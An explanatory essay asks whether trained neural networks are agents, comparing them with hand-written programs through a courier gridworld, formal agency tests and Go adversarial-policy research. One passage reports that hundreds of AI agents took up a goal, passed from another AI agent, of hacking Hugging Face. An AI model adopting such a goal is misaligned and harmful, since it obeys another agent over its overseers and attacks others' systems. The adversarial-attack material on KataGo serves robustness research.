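# Whether a Trained Neural Network Can Be Called an Agent: Flexibility, Habit and Coherence Compared with Engineered Software

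## The question, and the parts of an AI system it applies to

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. A learning procedure sets the weights, which determine what the network does. In ordinary software, people write the rules that the computer carries out. The *persona selection model*, a research summary from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, likewise states that AI assistants "aren't programmed like normal software".

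A trained neural network and a piece of engineered software can both play chess or steer a robot through a warehouse, and an onlooker may be unable to tell which is which. Yet people call the trained kind an "agent" far more readily, and companies now sell products under that name. Whether either one is an agent depends on the definition, and definitions differ. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, for instance, defines agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over extended periods, with animals as the model case.

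Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, accepts the old view that only the people who run software have goals, and not the software itself, for calculators and compilers. He rejects it for systems that browse the web and carry out long projects, arguing that talk of goals increasingly helps to describe and predict what they do. This is a practical argument, and one can check whether it holds for each system.

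### Training, weights and policies

Each step of a network's calculation is simple. A layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, adds more weights, and passes the result through a fixed function, often one that replaces every negative number with zero. The next layer does the same to the output. Levine says the largest networks have trillions of weights, far too many for anyone to choose by hand.

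In supervised training, developers collect inputs together with the right answers. A number called the loss measures how far the network's answers fall from the right ones. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

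Here $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L(w)$ for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ for the step size. Training repeats this step very many times.

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is first trained on ordinary text. It receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The right answer is the token that did come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls this stage pre-training. In a later stage, post-training, the weights are adjusted further so that the replies in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" come closer to those developers prefer.

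Reinforcement learning can train a network without giving it correct answers. The network acts, a scoring rule assigns a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to higher rewards more probable. The reward is a tool for training the network. Developers usually freeze the weights when training ends, and the reward then has no further effect. Levine warns that a network trained with a reward often does not go on to pursue that reward as its own goal, especially in surroundings unlike those of its training.

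Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. Levine writes it as $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of action $a$ given the history $h$ of everything observed and done so far. Hand-written programs also have policies, such as "stop if the light is red". The term applies regardless of where the rule came from or whether anything in it should be called a goal.

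### A courier, built twice

In a hypothetical example, a courier moves one square at a time on a five-by-five grid. Some squares are walls, and one holds a parcel that the courier must fetch in as few moves as it can. Claims about what the courier does rest on reasoning, not experiment.

Version A is a hand-written program that stores a map of the walls and the parcel's coordinates, say column 5, row 5. It marks the parcel's square 0, the open squares next to it 1, the unmarked open squares next to those 2, and so on until every reachable square has a number. The courier then always steps to a neighbouring square with a lower number. The trip from the opposite corner of an empty grid takes eight moves, and the courier can take any of 70 routes.

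Version B is a trained network. Its input is a picture of the grid, coded as 100 numbers, with four for each of the 25 squares to mark it as open, wall, courier or parcel. Its output is four probabilities, one for each direction. The trainers give a reward of 1 whenever the courier reaches the parcel and subtract a little for every step. Suppose they train it on a million random layouts with six walls each. There are about 60 million ways to place six walls, a courier and a parcel, so training covers less than 2% of them. Suppose the network still does well on new layouts of the same kind. Nobody gave it a distance or a coordinate, and whatever it uses in their place is encoded somewhere in the weights.

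On ordinary layouts the two versions look alike from outside. To separate them one has to change something.

If a wall is moved into the courier's path while it is on its way, version A will follow its old route into the wall if it drew its map only at the start. It will keep making this mistake until a programmer adds an instruction to look again. Version B, the network, receives a new picture before every move, so the moved wall is just another layout. The network seems more adaptable here, but this may be because of the layouts used in training. If the gap in the walls had always been near the right-hand edge, a tendency to keep right would have earned as much reward as an ability to find a way round. Testing the network with a gap on the left would show which it had learned.

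Suppose the box is now empty, so the parcel isn't worth the trip. Both versions still fetch it, version A because its program stores the parcel's coordinates but not its value, and version B because the picture looks the same as before. To fix version A, a programmer can add one line that keeps the courier in place if the parcel is worth less than the trip, and that line applies to every layout. Version B has no such line to edit, so its trainers would have to add the parcel's worth to the input, train it again, and then test whether the courier stays put on layouts that weren't in its training.

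The program has a clear advantage on a larger grid. On a grid of seven squares by seven, version A runs exactly as before. Version B cannot process the picture, because it now contains 196 numbers and the network accepts only 100. A different design of network, one that slides the same small set of weights across a picture of any size, would accept it, but we could not tell from the training whether its moves would still be good on routes longer than any it was rewarded for.

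Levine poses a close variant of the courier case as an open problem in mathematics. A network learns to collect a coin that sits at the right-hand end of a line. "Move right" and "go to the coin" are the same policy in training, and they differ only when someone moves the coin. For linear policies, the simplest kind, the input encoding provably determines which of the two the network learns, whatever the random starting weights. There is no such theorem for a two-layer network of finite width, even at a width of two. We can inspect version A's program to see what it will do with a moved coin, but mathematicians cannot yet derive what even this small network will do from its training set-up, so someone has to test it.

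### Four things that people call an agent

*Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explains that in reinforcement learning an agent was originally just a function that takes in an observation and returns an action. By that definition both couriers are agents, and so is a thermostat, which makes the question trivial. The term has since widened to cover the whole system that acts, and the same glossary states that "A policy is not an agent." People have applied the word, or attributed goals, at four different levels.

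The lowest level is the frozen weights. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, define the model as the abstract function that an architecture (the arrangement of layers) and a set of weights specify. The model is the same for every user and does not change in use. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, which is why *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls it stateless. The weights of version B are a file that one could copy onto a thousand couriers.

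A run is one continuous episode of the network in use, from its starting instructions to its last output, such as one delivery or one conversation with a chatbot. Two runs of the same weights can go very differently because each has its own history. A run is also distinct from the machine it runs on. Beckmann and Butlin point out that successive steps of one conversation may go to servers in different states, while a single processor may handle many conversations at once. They call the model at work on one conversation a virtual instance. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, instead draws the boundary around the conversation's thread of memory, which can continue even if the provider switches to another model halfway through.

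Some AI systems also present a character. Version B does not, since it produces only moves, but a language model usually answers as somebody. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use "characters" for the person-like things that language models simulate and that at least appear to have stable dispositions. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the network that produces its text, much as one distinguishes a character in a story from its author. The character and the network can be separated in practice. Loi (2026) observes in *This Is So Claude!* that another model or a human parodist can reproduce Claude's manner, and that Claude can follow an instruction to drop it.

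The broadest candidate is the whole system, weights and harness together. The harness is the ordinary software that calls the network repeatedly, carries out its chosen actions and gives it tools and memory. In version B, the harness is short. It draws the picture, calls the network, picks a move from the four probabilities, moves the courier, and stops when the courier reaches the parcel. For a language model, *SIA* (2026) includes in the harness the fixed instructions that precede every call, the code that routes the model's tool requests, and the code that extracts a final answer. Usage varies. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that makes the calls, but acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms.

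A harness can hold an AI system's memories, goals and plans. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes simulated people in a virtual town, Smallville. The program behind each person keeps a record of experiences and feeds the important ones from each day to a language model, which writes a plan for the next day. The goals and plans in such systems are sentences in a file that someone could open and change, and in that one respect the systems resemble version A more than version B.

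*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* writes $\theta$ for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold, and makes the system's policy depend on both, so a disposition found at one level need not exist at another. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the practice of questioning a bare language model and inferring from its answers how it would act inside a harness. The paper calls this inference strong and unsubstantiated, though it describes its own evidence against it as preliminary. The caution seems right, because a bare model that says it would never delete a customer's files is answering without access to any. Philosophers disagree about which of the four levels is best considered the agent, and their disagreement is hard to follow unless one distinguishes the levels.

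### What the word commits one to

Calling something an agent implies predictions about how it will behave in untested situations. If the courier's goal is to get the parcel, we should expect it to go round a new wall, follow the parcel to a new square, and stay at home once it knows the parcel is worthless. These predictions don't follow if it has instead learned to move up and to the right, though both descriptions may fit its ordinary deliveries equally well. Loi likewise argues that a character disposition supports expectations about how a system will respond in new conditions, and so goes beyond a record of its past behaviour.

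Keeling and Street explore a bolder view, on which successful prediction is all there is to having a mind. On this view, a thing has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it lets one predict it efficiently, accurately and robustly. They do not claim to have shown that this is true. One can leave the question undecided and still accept the weaker claim that an attribution that predicts badly should be dropped.

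Bad predictions can cause harm. Levine's example is a drone that delivers a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal, and that will set the pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway as the address. He also cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site. The goal came from another AI agent, not from a human. It matters a great deal here which of the four levels the goal belonged to. Every new run would begin with the goal if it lay in the weights, whereas a goal that arrived in a message may end with the run, and the remedy is to control the messages. Even then, a readiness to take up such goals could still lie in the weights.

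How well we can predict a system's behavior by treating it as an agent depends on flexibility, habit and coherence. Flexibility is the ability to change behavior appropriately when circumstances change. Levine's thermostat lacks flexibility. If its output is connected to an air conditioner instead of the heater, it will keep the air conditioner running as the room gets colder. Anyone who assumed that its goal was to keep the room warm would have predicted wrongly.

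A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers even after the outcome has lost its value. If version B could see that the box was empty and still went to fetch it, its behaviour would look like a habit. But version A behaves the same way without having learned anything, so the behaviour alone is not enough to identify a habit.

Coherence means that a system's actions do not undermine one another. Suppose version B gives "right" the highest probability on one square and "left" the highest on the square to its right, and the harness always picks the most probable move. The courier will step back and forth between the two squares forever, even though each move might look sensible on its own. Version A cannot get stuck this way on a fixed map, because every step takes it to a square with a smaller number.

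## Tests for calling a system an agent

The best-known definition of an agent in computer science comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They count as an agent anything that can be viewed as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. This is about as broad as the definition from reinforcement learning, which even a thermostat meets. Applying it requires only a list of the system's inputs and outputs, and nearly every system qualifies. Timaite and Castelle note in *Agents without Agency* that Russell and Norvig also had a stricter term, the truly autonomous agent, which can work in a wide variety of surroundings if it has time to adapt.

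Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, also writing in 1995, separated a weak notion of agency from a strong one. A weak agent runs without supervision, interacts with other agents, responds promptly to what it perceives, and takes the initiative. A strong agent also has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and obligations. Wooldridge and Jennings complained that nobody could produce a definition everyone accepted. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes and renews that complaint. Neither list helps much with the couriers, because neither includes a test for whether a courier takes the initiative or merely moves.

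### Does a goal explain the behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a thing if doing so successfully predicts its behaviour, a test shared by the view that Keeling and Street explore. Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent and expect it to do whatever would serve its desires, given its beliefs. He contrasted this with the physical stance, in which we work out what the thing will do from its make-up and the laws of physics.

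*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three systems. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground would not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, plays well even without searching through future positions. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. So describing a system in terms of goals can be justified even if the system does no planning.

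Orseau and colleagues set aside Dennett's design stance, which means predicting a thing's behavior from what it was built to do. For hand-written programs, this is often the best of his three stances. A programmer who has read courier A's source code can predict every move without mentioning a goal, but a passer-by who has only watched it will predict better by supposing that it wants the parcel. Orseau and colleagues accept that whether to call a system an agent depends on what the observer already knows.

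Their own method turns the comparison into a calculation. A device, in their sense, is a rule that links inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal together with the assumption that the system mostly picks actions that serve it. They give the two kinds of description equal odds at the start and apply Bayes' rule to the observed moves:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions assign to the moves, averaged over all the goals on the list, and $M_d$ is the same average for the devices.

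The test was applied to a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. The devices considered could react only to the cell in front and to the last move. The test classified a triangle running in circles as a device, along with one that turned whenever it met a wall. It classified a triangle that went straight to a balloon as an agent, at odds of about 940 to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36 was also classified as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple reaction was unlikely to lead there.

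### The courier as agent or device

A cut-down version of the calculation works for the courier. Suppose the walls leave a single shortest route to the parcel, four squares right along the bottom row and then four up the right-hand edge, and the courier takes it. Give each of the 25 squares an equal chance of being its goal (ignoring that some are walls), and suppose that the correct goal predicts each of the eight moves with probability 0.9. The probability of the whole trip on the goal hypothesis is then about

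$$\tfrac{1}{25} \times 0.9^8 \approx 0.017$$

A rule that picks among the four directions at random gives each a probability of 0.25, so the probability of the eight-move trip is $0.25^8$, or about 0.000015. The trip is more than a thousand times as probable under the goal hypothesis.

But an uninformed rule is a weak alternative to the goal hypothesis. Consider rules of the form "keep going one way until something blocks you, then go another way". There are only twelve of them, and one fits the trip perfectly. If that rule also gives each move a probability of 0.9, the twelve rules together give the trip a probability of at least $0.9^8/12$, or about 0.036. This is twice what the goal hypothesis gives, so on this evidence the courier is a device. The verdict depends heavily on which devices one includes in the list. If the list contains every possible program, it includes programs that plan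 towards goals. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then adds at most a fixed amount to the length of the description, and they discuss penalizing computing time as well as length.

Repeating the delivery on the same layout would not show whether the courier is pursuing a goal or following a memorised list of eight moves. Both explanations predict each move with probability 0.9, so even a thousand identical deliveries would not distinguish them.

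If a wall now blocks the bottom row and another route is open, a courier heading for the parcel should take the detour, while a courier repeating its list of moves should bump into the wall. If each hypothesis gives probability 0.9 to the move it predicts and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three, each move on which they disagree favours the one that predicted it by 27 to one. Two such moves favour it by 729 to one. Moving the parcel tests which goal the courier has. A courier whose goal is the parcel and a courier whose goal is column 5, row 5 would both have taken the detour, and they behave differently only when the parcel is somewhere else.

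### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would have followed a different policy if its actions had had different effects. Applying this definition requires experiments, because a record of past behaviour isn't enough. Their example against Orseau and colleagues is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water optimally, but by accident, and it would not change if the pipe were wider. They also note that the calculation with goals and devices doesn't work for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no description of the choice is shorter than the choice itself.

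The paper illustrates its method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. Trying to go right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.70, and trying to go left gets it with probability 0.30.

The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and lets the mouse learn about each change, for instance over repeated trials. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse should switch to going left. It should also switch direction if the ice becomes so bad that it usually sends the mouse the wrong way. A decision is whatever responds to changes like these. To find out what the decision is for, the experimenter cuts off everything downstream of a variable and checks whether the mouse still responds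 to changes in that variable. The mouse still responds to changes in whether it gets the cheese, so the cheese is the goal. Under assumptions that include rational choice, Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies who decides what, and for what purpose.

By Kenton and colleagues' test, a thermostat is not an agent, because its rule stays the same when someone turns the heater into a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, a trained reinforcement learning policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

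I think the couriers show that the definition needs care over what counts as the policy. When a wall appears, courier A can redraw its map and recompute its numbers, which changes its rule for which way to step from each square. That looks like an adapted policy. Courier B also goes round the wall, if training went well, but its function from pictures to moves does not change. One could reply that courier A's program is likewise a fixed function, from maps and positions to moves. The answer depends on whether the person setting up the model counts the map as part of the policy or as something the courier observes. The same problem arises for a language model with frozen weights that reads, halfway through a run, that a command now deletes files instead of saving them. If it then stops using the command, one could say that its policy has changed or that only its input has. Kenton and colleagues'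 phrase "in general" allows either reading.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They take a policy, the surroundings it acts in, and a utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. They then compute how much better one predicts the system's decisions by assuming that it pursues that utility than by guessing at random:

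$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the system's real policy, $D$ ranges over its decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The model policy $\pi'$ comes from a family that contains, for every possible level of success at $U$, the policy that reaches exactly that level and otherwise has maximum entropy, meaning it is as random as possible. Because the family covers every level, a system can count as goal-directed without performing perfectly. The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) after these policies.

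If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model policy does too, and its average log-probability for the mouse's choices is −0.50. A coin flip gets −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The courier has four options per move and could score at most about 11.1 over eight moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, though they mention that one could make its score negative.

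Researchers tested a measure of goal-directedness in a small windy grid with a cliff along one edge. As they made a good policy more random, its score fell towards zero. They also widened the target from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. The score for reaching the target fell, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence that a system is aiming at it. When they searched by computer for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed high, because the policy was heading for the nearest target squares and reaching those squares was a narrower goal that predicted its behaviour better.

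The score is informative only if the outcomes to measure are chosen well. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Scoring a language model on the text it writes therefore tells us little, and one would have to score it on some effect of the text instead. The measure also covers only the situations in which someone has run the system. If the layout never changes, a system that has memorised a route would get the same score as one with a real interest in the parcel. MacDermott and colleagues suggest telling the two apart with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues.

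Levine presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt on what interventions can reveal about an agent whose goal we know. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition decides which one works. If we vary how common the condition is and tell the agent each time, the point at which it switches treatments reveals what effects it expects from them. Under the theorem, if an agent chooses almost optimally across a large enough family of such changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its goal. When the goal is unknown, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairs fit. For example, a courier may walk to an empty corner because it wants a parcel that its old map places there, or because it wants to reach the corner itself.

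### Unity of purpose

One way to test whether a system is an agent is to examine its internal mechanisms. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that would separate systems that only seem to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilise them. On a realist account of this sort, a system has a goal if it contains an internal state that represents the goal and uses that state to decide what to do. On an instrumentalist account such as Dennett's, to have a goal is simply to show the right pattern of behaviour.

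Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that realists should require an agent's goals to cohere to some degree. An instrumentalist can attribute a goal only where it makes sense of a pattern in behaviour, so anything that counts as an agent on that account is already fairly coherent. Realist accounts don't guarantee this. If each internal state gets its content independently of the others, a system could have a dozen goals and calculate expertly how to reach each one, but keep undoing its progress towards one goal by pursuing another.

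In *Representation and Agency*, a summary of the paper, Shea gives a human example. He wants food and he wants his friends' good opinion, so he doesn't gorge himself at the buffet. This requires him to weigh the two goals against each other in a fairly stable way. Someone who favoured food at one moment and reputation the next would end up with little of either, however cleverly they pursued each one. The danger grows as a system's ways of choosing become more complex, which is why a good deal of incoherence is normal in people. Shea concludes that a realist account of agency should include mechanisms that keep a system's goals consistent. He thinks a system is more of an agent the more sophisticated these mechanisms are, and the better it is at representing goals and finding ways to reach them.

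The formal tests support the first half of the argument. One of Orseau and colleagues' triangles set off towards one balloon and then turned to another. When they allowed only one goal per trip, the device description fitted better than the agent description. When they allowed goals to change, with a small probability penalty for each change, the agent description fitted better by a huge margin. A behavioural test can therefore classify a somewhat inconsistent system as an agent, but each change of goal weakens the case, and a system that changed goals at every step would look like a device or like noise.

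The second half is less secure. Shea shows that a system with many goals needs coherence if it is to achieve them. It takes a further step to say that coherence is part of being an agent, and not just part of being a successful one. Courier A makes the difficulty plain. With its single goal it has all the unity one could ask for and hardly any mechanism for achieving it, since it has nothing to reconcile. If what counts is unity, courier A does very well, and if what counts is the sophistication of the mechanism, it does badly. Shea's wording favours the mechanism. (Formal conditions for coherence are a separate matter and come up later.)

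### Agency as a social relation

Timaite and Castelle think all these tests are mistaken in treating agency as a property that an individual system has to some degree. They draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give one another, or a machine, in particular situations. This status brings accountability, meaning that others may praise or blame the agent, grant it rights, and hold it to duties. Of the six definitions they examined from 1990s AI research, only Cristiano Castelfranchi's, from work on multi-agent systems, had any element of accountability, because it included obligations such as returning a favour.

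They also make the political point that a company that persuades the public its product is an agent may find it easier to blame the product when something goes wrong. They illustrate how agency can be spread across people and machines by comparing a person walking, a person driving, and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed. In each successive case, it is harder to decide who is responsible for a crash, and examining the car's network won't settle the question.

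This seems right about accountability but not about flexibility, the other half of Timaite and Castelle's framework, which they take from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, to design it to accomplish something, and to foresee how others will react. A system, or a group of people and machines, can have these capacities whether or not anybody gives it credit for them. For example, whether Courier B will go round a moved wall doesn't depend on whether people agree to call it an agent.

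Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, distinguishes the features by which people recognise an agent, such as a body and self-started movement, from those that make an agent hard to deal with, such as fast learning and flexible pursuit of a goal. He describes a network that recommends videos and was trained to maximise viewing time, which has few of the first kind and many of the second. Its users don't treat it as an agent, which is why it can work against their considered aims without their noticing. If agency were only what people attribute, these users would not have missed anything. We can ask both who must answer for a system and how it will behave when circumstances change, but answering one question doesn't answer the other. For example, a manufacturer remains answerable for a drone even if the drone plans its own route.

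### Verdicts on five systems

The online discussion *agency is not a natural kind* points out that a system can be an agent in one sense and not in another. The table applies the tests to five systems. Its entries come from reasoning about how each system works. Nobody has measured them, and the entries for language models are the least certain.

| System | Senses and acts | Goal or reaction rule | Adapts if its actions have new effects | Goal-directedness score | Unity of purpose |
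|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Close to a tie | No; yes together with its designers | Above zero for room temperature | Yes, with a single goal |
| Courier A (hand-written) | Yes | Goal, once layouts vary | Yes if it redraws its map; no if it draws it once | High for reaching the parcel's stored position | Yes, on a fixed map |
| Courier B (trained, frozen) | Yes | Goal, on layouts like those in training | No, strictly; yes together with its training | High on familiar layouts, unknown on others | No guarantee; it may step back and forth |
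| Language model that only continues text | Only if text counts as surroundings | Mostly a rule for continuing text | No | Uninformative for its own text | None needed from one text to the next |
| Language model in a tool-using harness | Yes | Often a goal, when it has a task | Perhaps, within a run, if it learns of the change | Usable for results such as the state of a file | Depends on the instructions and stored plans |

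Courier A passes every test in the table when given a map that it updates, even though it is a planner written entirely by hand.

Räz (2016) would object, because he argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that an agent must control what it does, that control requires the mechanism behind the action to be the agent's own, and that a mechanism becomes the agent's own only through learning. His model case is a simple program that defends a line against an attacker, who shows an arrow before each move. The program starts with no information about what the arrows mean and learns this by being rewarded for successful blocks. As it learns, control passes gradually from its designers to the program. On this view, courier B has at least a claim to agency, while courier A has none.

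But suppose an engineer typed in the same weights that courier B acquired in training. The copy would respond to every moved wall and parcel exactly as courier B does, yet Räz would have to call one of them an agent and not the other. His criterion may well matter for deciding whose control an action was under, but it makes no difference to what either of them will do next. So for predicting behaviour, having a designer doesn't rule out agency, and courier A has done better on these tests than courier B.

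## How programs and trained networks store behaviour, and how each adapts

Couriers A and B can make the same delivery with the same moves, but they store their behaviour in different forms, so changing it takes different work. Courier A's program stores the parcel's position, the map and the numbering routine separately, each under its own name, and an explicit branch (an "if" instruction) picks the step. A programmer can see which lines produce which behaviour. She can also replace the numbering routine without changing the map, provided the new routine takes in and returns the same kind of data. Programmers call such separable blocks modules.

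Nobody can point to where courier B stores the parcel's position. In a dense network, where almost no weight is zero, every move uses most of the weights, and every weight helps produce moves on many layouts. A unit, or neuron, is one of the numbers that a layer passes to the next, and the same unit often responds to unrelated features of the input. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

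A layer with two units can represent three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Neither unit is dedicated to a single feature. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adds the results. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the two false ones. If the first two features occur together, the reading for each is only 0.5, so the scheme works well as long as features seldom coincide.

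In his classic comparison, *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) called both hand-written systems and neural networks inflexible, although people often infer from this difference in storage that learned systems are flexible and hand-written ones brittle. He thought hand-written systems of rules and symbols were good at systematic search, managing subgoals and causal analysis, but poor wherever many weak clues interact. He thought networks were good at recognising patterns but bad at structured reasoning, and he wanted systems that combined the two.

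He did not expect networks to parse nested phrases in general, but today's language models routinely handle nested sentences and program code. His complaint that programs and networks were each inflexible in their own way still suggests that flexibility is more than one ability. It covers at least four, and a system can have one and lack another: coping with unfamiliar input, surviving damage, being open to deliberate change, and adapting during use while the code or weights stay fixed.

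### Unfamiliar input

ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, is the standard example of brittleness. It searched the user's sentence for keywords. A rule attached to the keyword put parts of the sentence into a ready-made reply, so "I am unhappy" might produce a question about how long the user had been unhappy. If ELIZA found no keyword, it gave a stock phrase such as "Please go on", even when the sentence meant the same as one it had a rule for.

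Rule-based expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge as a list of if-then rules, have a similar weakness. According to Minsky, a rule acts only when the situation precisely matches its "if" part. A rule for fevers above 38 degrees does nothing at 37.9, whatever the other symptoms are. He reported that networks had correctly recognised patterns that were new or incomplete. For example, a unit that adds up ten equally weighted clues and responds when at least seven are present will still recognise a pattern with three clues missing.

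But a programmer can also write a tolerant rule by hand, such as "at least seven of these ten". The tolerance comes from adding up evidence, and learning is just one way to build a system that does this. Hand-written rules can also cover far more cases than their author examined. Courier A, unlike courier B, works on a grid of any size because its instructions refer to "every open neighbour". It would still fail on something its author left out altogether, such as a one-way door.

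The strongest evidence that learned behaviour is not necessarily flexible comes from the board game Go. KataGo, which plays Go far better than the best humans, combines a network that learned by playing against itself with a hand-written search through future positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other networks solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo.

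The first adversary in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The adversary secured one corner and left stones scattered elsewhere. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed as well, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, it got no points for the territory around the scattered stones.

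Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which found a different one. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Both adversaries play Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo with the ring strategy without a computer's help.

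The result is damaging because KataGo's weak spot is so simple. It can't detect a danger to the ring that amateurs can see. This is damaging even if, as Wang and colleagues grant, any player of so complex a game has weak spots, and even if an opponent who trains against a frozen copy is bound to find one. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, separate the strength of a disposition (how reliably it shows in given conditions) from its robustness (how wide the range of conditions is). KataGo's disposition to play well is very strong, but less robust than its record against ordinary opponents suggested.

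Nor was the hole easy to close. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added hand-constructed ring positions to its training. The resulting network never lost to the original adversary. After further training that used 8% of the computation spent on the defence, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy.
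- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A fresh attacker then won 81% of games against the final version at a moderate level of search, having used less than 5% of its training computation.
- They replaced KataGo's original network design with a transformer, the design behind language models. They trained it to professional strength, and ring attacks beat it too.

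The last result rules out the original network design as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that evaluates positions in the same way seldom creates positions that both misjudge. Hand-written Go programs were still weaker overall. Before trained networks arrived, they needed a handicap of several stones to beat professionals. The trained network handles far more positions than any hand-written program did, but it fails on a simple kind of position that its training did not cover.

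### Damage

Engineers call it graceful degradation when a damaged system works slightly worse instead of failing. Dense networks are reputed to degrade this way, and there is direct evidence from removing single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set individual weights of small language models to zero and measured how much worse the models predicted text. In their sample from Pythia-70m, a dense model with about 70 million parameters, no single removal changed the average loss by as much as 0.0001. An increase of that size lowers the probability of the right token by about a hundredth of one per cent.

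Programs are less fragile than their reputation suggests. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) took 22 programs, from short sorting routines to widely used tools, and made one random change at a time, either copying a statement to a random place, deleting one, or swapping two. They changed only code that the programs' tests ran, because the tests could not have detected changes elsewhere. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

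Weak tests could explain such numbers, so the researchers checked for this. In four sorting programs whose tests ran every instruction, 26.7% of the changes were still harmless. They also read 35 altered versions of one sorting program that had passed its tests, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal variables without consequence, and six did needless extra work. Some steps in a program can happen in either order, such as sorting the left and right halves of a list.

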